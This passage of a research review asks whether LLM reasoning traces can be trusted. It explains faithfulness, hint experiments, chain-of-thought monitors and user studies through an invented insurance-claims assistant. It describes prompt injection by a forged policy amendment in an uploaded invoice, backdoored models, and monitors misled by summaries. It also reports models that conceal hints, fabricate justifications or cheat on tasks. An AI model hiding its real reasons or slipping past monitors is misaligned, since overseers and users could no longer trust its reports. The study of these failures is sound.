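# Can the Reasoning of an LLM Application Be Trusted? Failures, Attacks and Ways of Checking

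## What a reasoning trace is and what it would mean to trust it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM application is a product built around such a model, with its own instructions, retrieved documents, tools and interface. Many current models are reasoning models, which write intermediate text before they answer. In this text, the reasoning trace, they restate the task, try approaches and check results. Researchers mostly call it the chain of thought, or CoT. Developers train models to write it because it improves answers on mathematics, programming and other work with many steps.

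People also use the trace as evidence, though of different things. A user may read it to decide whether to believe an answer. An auditor may go back to it after a complaint, and a company may run a monitor over it (usually a second model) to catch misbehaviour.

The differences are easier to see with an invented insurance assistant that reads a claim and a policy, reasons, and decides. A homeowner claims £4,200 for a kitchen floor that a burst pipe ruined on 3 March. She reports the damage on 20 March and attaches a plumber's report. Her policy covers sudden escapes of water, excludes leaks lasting more than two weeks, requires notice within 30 days, and has a £500 excess, the part she pays herself. The assistant's trace goes through the cover, the exclusion, the notice period and the excess, and the assistant approves £3,700.

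### How a model writes a trace

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one pass it takes in all the text so far and puts out a single token. The software appends that token, and the next pass takes in the slightly longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". Once the assistant has written "4,200 minus 500 is", the next pass processes those words together with the claim and the policy, and "3,700" comes out. If someone changed the 500 to 50 just before that pass, the rest of the reasoning would run on from the wrong number. So the trace is an input to the decision as well as a record of it, and anyone who can alter it can alter what happens next.

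The tokens are also the only thing that carries information from one pass to the next. During a pass, the network computes numbers called activations. Software caches some of them to save time, but the model could recompute the same values from the text. Levy and colleagues compare the situation to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add one word before each reset. You would write down intermediate results but not everything you did in your head, and you might use abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

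*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much can happen in those ten seconds. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can run without passing through readable text. A transformer, the standard LLM design, can do many operations in parallel within a pass but only a limited number in sequence. With $L$ layers, $T$ tokens of text and activations of width $D$, its depth grows as $L(\log T + \log D)$. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds are 4,490 operations for the one-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. If a task needs a longer chain than the model's depth allows, the model has to put some of its intermediate results into the trace.

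This is probably the best general argument that traces on hard tasks contain real reasoning, but it is much weaker for easy tasks. The kitchen claim takes only a few comparisons and a subtraction, so a current model could plausibly decide it before writing anything. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed activations on 12 datasets and found that on simpler tasks the early activations may already capture a coarse gist.

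The argument also depends on the design of the model. In a recurrent network, which passes activations from token to token, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its logarithm. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test of readability, under which the model must have learned its tokens from material people can understand and its developers must not have added other kinds of output since. By that test, depth has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years. Designs that feed activations straight back into the network could increase it greatly.

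Even the part that does reach the page need not mean what it appears to mean. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes a number sequence step by step, but adds 10 to each number it writes and subtracts 10 from each number it reads. It works perfectly, and an observer reads every intermediate value wrong. (That shows only that such a code is possible. How often real traces contain one is an empirical question.)

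### Four levels of observation

The conclusions an observer can draw depend on what they can see. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels, from closest to the computation to farthest from it: the activations, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a summary, and the explanation that a user sees.

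Suppose the plumber's report mentions that the joint "had been weeping for a while". In the model's activations, that phrase may or may not affect the outcome. The raw trace raises the question of whether the exclusion for slow leaks applies, but moves on with little argument. The summary reads, "Checked cover, exclusions, notice and excess." The letter to the homeowner reads, "We have approved your claim because your policy covers burst pipes." A claims manager deciding which approvals to recheck would need the passage that the summary left out.

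Li and colleagues expect this sort of loss. A summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and it may add coherence that the reasoning never had. The final explanation may then be written to be clear, to comply with company policy or to persuade. They did not test any of this, because their experiments cover only activations and raw traces.

Developers cannot get the raw trace from the largest commercial services. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says that the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens and returns a summary only on request. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns a Claude model's raw trace, that a different model writes the summary, and that on newer models the summary field stays empty unless the developer asks for it. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists an encrypted form of the reasoning state, which is always present, and an optional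 summary. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas while preventing misuse, but they leave a lot out. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) put the hidden traces at about five times the length of the displayed summaries, and found one summary that kept only the closing remarks about how to format the answer.

### What makes a claim a security claim

Nobody could test the claim "The assistant reasons reliably" without a more precise definition. Cryptographers have dealt with this problem for longer than AI researchers have. In their textbook, Katz and Lindell treat formal definitions of security as prerequisites for designing, using or studying a scheme, and they ask designers to state any unproven assumption precisely and keep it as small as possible. A University of Edinburgh (2023) lecture on encryption splits such a definition into a guarantee, which is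 what the designer wants to achieve or to stop an attacker from achieving, and a threat model, which describes the attacker's assumed capabilities.

A security claim for the insurance assistant might be that no instruction in a document a claimant uploads can change the amount the assistant approves, provided that the insurer wrote the assistant's instructions and runs the same model it tested. A successful attack would disprove this. Average accuracy does not establish it, because an assistant that handles 98 in 100 insurance claims correctly may still fail when a dishonest claimant chooses which kind of claim to send. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) argues more generally that without a stated property, developers patch each new attack and no one can tell whether the patches are complete.

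The claim must also specify an adversary. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an adversary by position, knowledge of the system, goal, and persistence, meaning whether they get one attempt or many. For reasoning traces, four positions matter most.

In the familiar case, outsiders can put text in front of the model. They include the claimant, the plumber and the author of any web page that the assistant looks up. Chu ranks this surrounding environment lowest in trust, below the developer, operator and user, but observes that most agent software treats input from it as highly trustworthy.

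The insurer probably did not train its own model, and it may have bought its prompts too. A supplier can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. *TraceGuard* (2026) deals with backdoored models whose stated reasoning does not match the real decision. Its defence treats every trace as untrusted input that needs checking before other software acts on it.

The provider runs the model and filters the trace. Even if the provider is not hostile, an insurer that audits only summaries depends on the provider's honesty and on the quality of a summarising model that the insurer has never examined. Any claim that the trace can be trusted should state both assumptions.

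The last position is held by the trained model itself. This is unusual by the standards of cryptography, which normally assumes that the honest party's own program does what its designer specified. The model can hold this position without intending anything. Levy and colleagues note that when training rewards only the final answer, the trace can take any form that helps produce that answer, even if it doesn't accurately describe the computation.

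### Six properties, and how the assistant can fail each

A trace is valid if each step follows from the facts of the task and the earlier steps. Suppose the assistant counts 47 days from 3 to 20 March, so it finds the notice late and declines the claim. The trace is invalid because the correct count is 17 days. Validity is the easiest property on the list to check from the text and the case file alone.

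Faithfulness means that the trace reflects the computation and the influences that produced the answer. Say the file contains a colleague's note suggesting a settlement of £3,700. The assistant writes its tidy derivation and arrives at £3,700. Had the note suggested £2,900, the assistant would have arrived at £2,900, with a deduction for wear and tear to make up the difference. Every step of the first trace follows from the policy, so the trace is valid. It is also unfaithful, because the figure came from the note and the trace never mentions the note. (Experiments that hide a hint in the question look for this pattern in real models.)

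A trace can also be faithful but invalid, as this one is if the miscount of 47 days really led the assistant to decline. In its instructions to the judging model, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for faithfulness, allows for a trace that truthfully represents "flawed but genuine" reasoning. An insurer should probably prefer this failure to a valid but unfaithful trace, since a reader can find the mistake and correct it.

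Researchers do not agree on an exact definition of faithfulness. Li and colleagues require that the activations encode a step's content and that this encoding contribute causally to the output. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) instead requires the relevant information to flow from the prompt $P$ through the trace $C$ to the answer $A$, and sets three requirements. The trace must contain the information that leads to the answer (sufficiency). Given the trace, the prompt must add almost no information about the answer, so that the conditional mutual information $I(P;A \mid C)$ is close to zero (completeness). The trace must also contribute causally to the answer (necessity). A trace can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The derivation of £3,700 is sufficient, since a reader could get the figure from it, but it is not necessary if the assistant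 would have approved the same sum with the derivation deleted.

Integrity means that no unauthorised party can change the reasoning or steer it to a conclusion of their choosing. The usual definition is narrower. *Integrity* (2025), a glossary entry that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took from the US standards institute NIST, covers only unauthorised changes to data after its creation. Suppose the plumber's invoice includes a paragraph that looks like a policy amendment and waives the excess for kitchens. The assistant reads it with the rest of the file and approves the full £4,200. An outsider has chosen the conclusion without altering the trace. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* uses the separate term "judgment integrity" for protection against manipulation of a model's judgment.

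NIST's glossary defines *authenticity* as the property that data "originated from its purported source". A trace is authentic if the stated model produced it in the stated session at the stated time. A year later the homeowner disputes her settlement, and the insurer gives the ombudsman a text file. Nothing in the file shows that the reasoning didn't come from another customer's claim, a newer model, or an employee who typed it that morning. Proof of origin would rule these out, but the trace could still be invalid or unfaithful.

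Confidentiality means that the trace does not reveal private data to people who should not have it. The homeowner took 17 days to report the damage because she was in hospital, and she attached her discharge letter. While checking the notice period, the assistant copies her diagnosis into its trace, and the application shows traces to the repair contractor. The answer, "£3,700 approved", contains nothing private, so a filter that inspected only answers would have missed the leak.

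Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from what it is allowed to see. The insurer forbids its assistant to consider a customer's postcode and runs a second model to catch violations. In one case the raw trace mentions the postcode in half a sentence, but the monitor receives only the summary, which omits it, and reports no problem. Monitorability can conflict with confidentiality, because hiding the trace from everyone would have protected the diagnosis but also kept the monitor from checking the reasoning. The insurer has to decide who sees which level.

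Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put a number on what a trace contributes. They take two ideal monitors, one that sees only the prompt and one that sees the trace as well, and subtract the accuracy of the first from that of the second:

$$\delta = \alpha_{\mathrm{CoT}} - \alpha_{\mathrm{Prompt}}$$

A positive $\delta$ means that the trace holds something useful, but an actual monitor may not find it. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models grade 59 security analyses by an open-weight DeepSeek model. The jury saw the code, the trace, the answer and even the reference answer. Its grades matched the human ones 42% of the time, whereas always voting "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. A second human with the same material agreed moderately well with the first, so the jury probably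 had enough information but judged it poorly.

In their other study, a monitor correctly judged in all 22 cases whether a misleading appeal to authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the perfect score is no evidence that the trace helped. Both samples are small, but they make it hard to accept any figure for monitorability reported without a named monitor and a baseline.

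### Reasoning safety

Other definitions of trustworthy reasoning are narrower. *ReFIne* (2025), a training method, defines it as a trace that people can follow, that reflects the model's actual process, and that ends with a well-calibrated estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. None of these criteria covers reasoning that is under attack.

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a security definition. It calls a chain of reasoning safe if it meets three conditions. Task fidelity requires the reasoning to understand the task and its constraints correctly, so an assistant that assessed the kitchen under the rules for flood damage would fail. Inferential validity requires every step to agree with the conditions of the task and with all earlier steps, which the 47-day count does not. Process integrity requires the reasoning to make effective progress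 towards an answer, so an assistant would fail if it rechecked the excess forever, drifted to an unrelated topic, or gave a figure with no steps behind it. The paper derives six types of unsafe behaviour from these conditions: misinterpretation, logical fallacy, calculation error, reasoning loop, goal deviation and premature conclusion. It assumes an attacker who can control text that reaches the model but cannot tamper with the monitor, a second model that checks each step as it is written.

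Of the six properties, this definition includes validity, which it splits between its first two conditions. The third condition adds something the six lack, since a trace can be valid at every step and still repeat itself needlessly, which costs the insurer money. But "process integrity" does not mean protection from tampering. In the example of the invoice with the forged amendment, if the checker accepts the whole file as the statement of the task, the assistant has understood the task, each step follows, and the reasoning goes directly to £4,200. The trace can meet all three conditions even though an outsider dictated the result. The unfaithful £3,700 trace also meets them. The definition does not cover authenticity or confidentiality.

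Wang and colleagues have evidence that their list of error types is complete. Three annotators went through 2,429 chains, some from ordinary benchmarks and some from attacks, and never chose the option "other error type". This is good evidence that the list covers flaws visible in the text. But the annotators had only the text, so they could not have marked an influence that the trace leaves out or a trace that came from somewhere else.

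The scheme assumes monitorability. The monitor needs the raw trace while the model is still writing it, so Wang and colleagues restrict their design to self-hosted models and services that expose the intermediate steps. An insurer whose assistant runs on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models could not use the design, because it gets a summary of the trace at most.

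## Experiments that hide a hint in the question

In the kitchen claim, the assistant took its figure from a colleague's note and wrote a derivation that never mentioned the note. Nobody could discover this from the trace alone, but a researcher who controls the file can remove the note, run the claim again and see whether the figure changes. Hint experiments apply the same test to hundreds of questions, usually multiple-choice ones, because a changed answer is easy to spot.

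The procedure that Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows is typical. Young took 498 questions with four options each from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two standard tests of academic knowledge, and drew one wrong option per question at random as the target. The experiment then has four steps:

1. The model answers the question as it stands.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint towards the target, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
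3. The researcher keeps the case only if the answer has changed and the new answer is the target.
4. A classifier, which may be a text search or a second language model, decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The third step is there because a trace has nothing to acknowledge if the hint had no effect. The result is a simple fraction, the admission rate:

$$\text{admission rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

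Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions without the hint and never picks the target. With the hint, it picks the target on 200 of them, and 80 of those 200 traces acknowledge the hint. The admission rate is 40%.

But models also change their answers when no hint is added. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that randomness and sensitivity to wording made models switch on about 1–5% of questions, compared with roughly 10–30% when they added a cue. If the model in the example switched to the target on 30 questions when run again without the hint, then up to 30 of the 200 switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, and omitting it from those traces would be correct.

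Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a correction for this. If $p_1$ is the share of answers that land on the target with the hint and $p_0$ the share without it, then the hint must have influenced at least this fraction of the target answers:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.20 - 0.03}{0.20} = 0.85$$

Dividing the admission rate by $R$ (and capping the result at 1) gives 0.40 / 0.85, or 47%. The hint may have contributed to some of the other 30 answers, so the true rate lies between 40% and 47%, provided the 80 acknowledgements are genuine. Nobody can tell which 30 answers these were, so the correction applies only to sets of traces. The correction is much larger for weak hints. If 10% of answers moved to the hinted option and 5% would have moved there anyway, the corrected rate would be double the raw one.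 Young reports the raw rate.

### The early results

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models' answers followed these features while their traces hardly ever mentioned them. According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this ruled out a simple picture in which the question determines the trace and the trace alone determines the answer. If that picture were right, two matching traces that don't mention the authority should lead to the same answer, whatever the authority recommended.

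Developers had not trained those older models to reason at length. Chua and Evans compared three early reasoning models with their conventional counterparts and found that the reasoning models acknowledged a cue's influence much more often. When a professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Repeating the professor's view did not count unless the response also suggested that the model would otherwise have answered differently. But when the user merely objected and asked "Are you sure?", all the models scored close to zero.

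*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the best-known figures. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. According to Young, traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were probably not due to lack of space.

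### How much the classifier matters

Young ran the experiment on twelve open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 influenced answers that a text classifier could judge. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the admission rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues had reported. Young offers three possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge used a broader criterion.

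The effect of the judge is the easiest of these to isolate, because one can run several classifiers over the same traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, did so with three. A text search with 38 patterns gave an admission rate of 74.4%. The same search, with a panel of three language models to vote on whatever it missed, gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. (The first figure is shaky, since the paper's own breakdown by type of hint implies about 82% for the search alone.) The differences between the last two methods are much larger for some hints than for others:

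| Hint | What the prompt adds | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | Tags that list B as the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects B | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed B | 88.4% | 79.4% |

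For the professor hint, the search-and-panel method accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only 2 that the other method rejected. A typical disputed trace mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and says it also arrives at B. The search accepts the trace because it mentions the professor. Sonnet had to judge whether the hint was a *reason* for the answer, and it rejected the trace because it classified the chemistry as independent work.

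Young calls both readings defensible, and as definitions they are. But the sample contains only answers that changed to B once the professor was mentioned, so in most of these cases the chemical reasoning was probably not independent of that mention. A user who believed such a trace would be misled, though a monitor could at least follow up on the professor's name. The 97% is therefore closer to how often an alert monitor could use the trace, and the 54% is closer to how often the trace accurately explains the answer.

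The choice of classifier also changes which models look best. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve under the search-and-panel method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. No person labelled any of the traces, so it is unclear which method better matches the judgment of a careful human reader. DeepSeek-R1 has published rates of 39%, 59%, 74.8% and 94.8%, all from slightly different hints, prompts and judges, so rates from different papers should not be used to compare models.

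### What the thinking contains and the answer leaves out

With open-weight models, researchers can read both the trace (the model's "thinking") and the answer a user would see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the two texts separately for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where one of the same twelve models gave the hinted wrong answer.

Hint-related words appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of cases, in both the thinking and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. The thinking-only share was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash but 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, and none of the 819 answers by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained hint-related words. The results also varied with the kind of hint. Models that followed the professor mentioned the professor in both texts 58.8% of the time, but when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given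 earlier, the words appeared only in the thinking in 72.2% of cases.

Young also read more than 60 cases closely. Models that left the hint out of their answers most often replied with just a letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly worked out that the answer was A, noted that the answer key listed C, decided to go with C, and replied "C". This reply hides the basis of the answer but doesn't misstate it. A few cases were worse. On a question about diabetic patients and catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking supported option B, but its answer defended the hinted option D with an explanation about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the thinking. One GPT-OSS-120B trace included a plan to avoid stating that the hinted option was false.

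Young's preferred hypothesis, which the experiment does not test, is that training causes most of the gap, although these last examples look like concealment. If rewards depend only on whether the final answer is correct, nothing in training encourages a model to mention the hint in its answer as well as in its thinking.

The percentages need some caution because the keywords include words that turn up in ordinary reasoning, such as "consistent" for the earlier-answer hint and "source" for metadata. A trace of several thousand tokens has many chances to match one by accident, while a one-letter answer has none, so the answer format explains some of the gap between the two. But the cause makes little difference to someone who sees only the answer. An insurer that kept its assistant's letters and discarded the traces would lose most of the evidence that a colleague's note had affected a settlement.

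### Cues that arrive through tools

In all these experiments, the hint is in the user's own message. An insurance assistant gets much of its information by opening files and emails through tools, and it may have to infer facts that they don't state directly. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether these differences matter. They gave models scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, with a cue that revealed which side the user would prefer. The cue was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. Exactly the same text was placed either in the user's message or in the output of a tool.

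They also asked for more than a mention. A trace counted only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Let $F$ be the share of all answers that follow the cue, and $V$ the share of those cue-following answers whose trace records the decision. The rate of unrecorded adoption is then

$$U = F(1 - V)$$

If 50 of 100 answers follow the cue and 30 of those 50 traces record the decision, $V$ is 0.6 and $U$ is 0.2.

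All 15 open-weight models in the study recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool or when they had to infer the preference. The difference in $V$ between user messages and tool output ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Unrecorded adoption was higher for tool output on every model, by 0.03 to 0.21.

Instructions did not reliably help. When the system prompt told models to name the source of each relevant piece of information, the gap in unrecorded adoption narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unrecorded adoption rose for cues in user messages. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

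Gema and colleagues then gave transcripts from eight of the models to a monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, and asked it to score how far the assistant had tailored its answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the monitor reached 0.71 to 0.73 when it saw both the reasoning trace and the answer. The trace added only 0.01 to 0.02 over the answer alone for cues in user messages, and made no detectable improvement for cues from tools. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained a little from the trace in every condition.

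Some of this may be coincidence rather than unfaithfulness. Each issue had only two sides, and answers matched the cued side in 43% to 58% of the counted cases. Gema and colleagues removed some coincidences by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position even without the cue, but they did not subtract a chance rate like $p_0$ above. If models ignore tool output more often than they ignore the user, more of the matching answers in the tool condition will be coincidences, and their traces will contain no decision to follow the cue. Gema and colleagues state that they measured what appears in the traces, not what caused the answers. They also wrote the tool calls themselves, so the models never chose which file to open.

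### What a low admission rate means

A low admission rate shows that information can change a model's answer without a reader being able to tell from the trace. If the trace doesn't mention a colleague's note, an auditor therefore cannot conclude that the note played no part in a settlement. Even with an admission rate of 90%, nobody could guarantee that every factor behind a decision will appear in the reasoning.

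A trace's failure to mention the hint does not show that the model was trying to hide anything, or that the written steps had no effect on the answer. The hint might lead the model to write arguments for the hinted answer, and those arguments might then lead it to give that answer. A trace can also be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, attribute part of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint experiments to such omissions, because a trace is much shorter than the computation behind it and has to leave things out.

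The rate also doesn't measure how often models omit influences in ordinary use. The hints in Young's experiment all point to wrong answers, and models may treat helpful hints differently. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Emmons and colleagues make a more fundamental objection in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Copying a professor's answer takes no reasoning, so a model can settle on that answer before it writes anything and then rationalise it in the trace. Traces should be more reliable when a task needs more sequential reasoning than the model can do without writing it down, because a monitor can then read the steps the model had to write. If so, hint experiments have found failures where traces should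 be least reliable, and they are weak evidence about a model that must plan something long and difficult.

The evidence supports a good deal of this. Emmons and colleagues found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability on tasks where the model needed its trace. Bürger and colleagues confirmed that, in a standard hint experiment, their models could reach the hinted answer with no trace at all. But they also found that a factor can regularly influence an answer that the model could not have reached without its trace, and still go almost unmentioned there. (Whether a trace was necessary is hard to establish from the text, and tests that look inside the model can help.)

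METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experimented with more complex hints and argued in 2025 that traces may be highly informative even when they are unfaithful. A monitor needs only enough detail about the computation to notice the behaviour it is looking for, and a model that cheats on a long programming task may have to write down quite a lot about how to cheat. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors reading the traces of frontier models caught this kind of cheating very reliably. Young's keyword counts also support METR's argument, since the thinking contained hint-related words in almost 88% of cases.

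This is a good argument for running monitors, but it helps less with some of the questions people try to answer by reading a trace. The insurer that forbids its assistant to consider postcodes wants to know whether a postcode had even a small influence on a particular decision. A postcode can influence a model without the model planning anything, and nothing about the task forces the model to mention the postcode in its trace.

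### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint experiments are running out of cases to score, because better models follow planted hints less often. This had not yet happened with the open-weight models in Young's sample, each of which followed between 20% and 45% of hints on average. But developers of the strongest models do face this problem. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

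Their alternative starts from what an explanation is for. If it reflects how a model makes decisions, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer and a new patient who differs in one or two features. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $a_1$ its accuracy with them, the score is

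$$\text{normalised simulatability gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

A predictor that improves from 70% to 79% has gained 9 of the 30 points available, for a score of 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped predictors, with scores between 11% and 37%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they gave predictors the reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped both human participants and model judges, though the size of the effect depended on how the new cases were constructed.

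An explanation might improve prediction without being faithful, because any sensible argument for an answer might help a predictor. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did slightly better in all five families, by at most 4.3 points. For Qwen 3, the score was 34.2% with its own explanations and 31.2% with another model's. A model's explanation therefore does seem to contain something that a model from another family could not supply, but most of the benefit comes from what another competent model would also have written.

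The scores are also averages over cases in which the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning. They varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes diagnoses to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that its principle is not to intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

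## User studies of people who are shown the reasoning

An explanation can mislead the person who reads it even if it helps a second model predict what the first one will do. A claims handler at the insurer mainly wants to know whether a settlement is right. A trace that omitted a colleague's note could still be useful to her if it helped her approve good decisions and send back bad ones. Several experiments have tested whether showing people traces helps them do this.

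### Judging answers that people cannot check

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates because they wanted participants who could follow the reasoning but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. They gave each participant eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's IIT JEE-Advanced engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of them correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each of the model's answers was correct and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

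The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the other four also saw one thing: R1's raw trace, a short summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments. For the one-sided version, it was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

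$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
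| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' numbers don't support two of their conclusions about traces. They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness", and that both significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. But the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust of the five groups. Compared with that group, people who saw a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones.

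One can check this from the accuracy figures. Since half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of right answers accepted (the recall) and the share of wrong answers rejected. So

$$\text{wrong answers rejected} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - \text{recall}$$

The paper's main accuracy table, which differs slightly from the figures above, gives about 45% with traces, 47% with the answer alone and 53% with arguments on both sides. The direct counts give 46%, 46% and 53%. By either calculation, people caught wrong answers about as often with traces as with the answer alone.

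Palod and colleagues acknowledge the awkward result in a footnote. They believe the answer-only group did badly because people with limited knowledge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones when they see only the answer. This is plausible, but it implies that the traces gave the other group some useful information. The results still support a narrower version of the headline claim, that traces made people more willing to accept answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones. That is discouraging for an insurer that wants its claims handlers to catch mistakes, since participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

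The samples are also too small to rank most of the conditions. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, and the 95% confidence intervals on the rates of accepting them are nearly 20 points wide. In the paper's regressions, people who saw both sides judged more accurately than those who saw only the answer (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw the one-sided argument (p = 0.017), but did not differ significantly from those who saw traces. Every published test uses the two-sided group as its reference, so none compares traces with the answer alone, which is the comparison needed to support the headline.

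Participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes 83.0% of the time for a one-sided argument that a different model, V3, had written afterwards, but only 56.5% of the time for R1's own trace. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

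The feeling of having understood was a weak sign that the answer was right. The published rates imply that 55% of answers with helpful traces were right, compared with 44% of those with unhelpful ones. People treated this slight difference as if it were very large.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a much smaller study. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. If most of the explanations supported correct answers, the volunteers would have become more accurate simply by following them. For this reason, the exam study fixed the share of wrong answers at half.

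### Solving problems with the model's help

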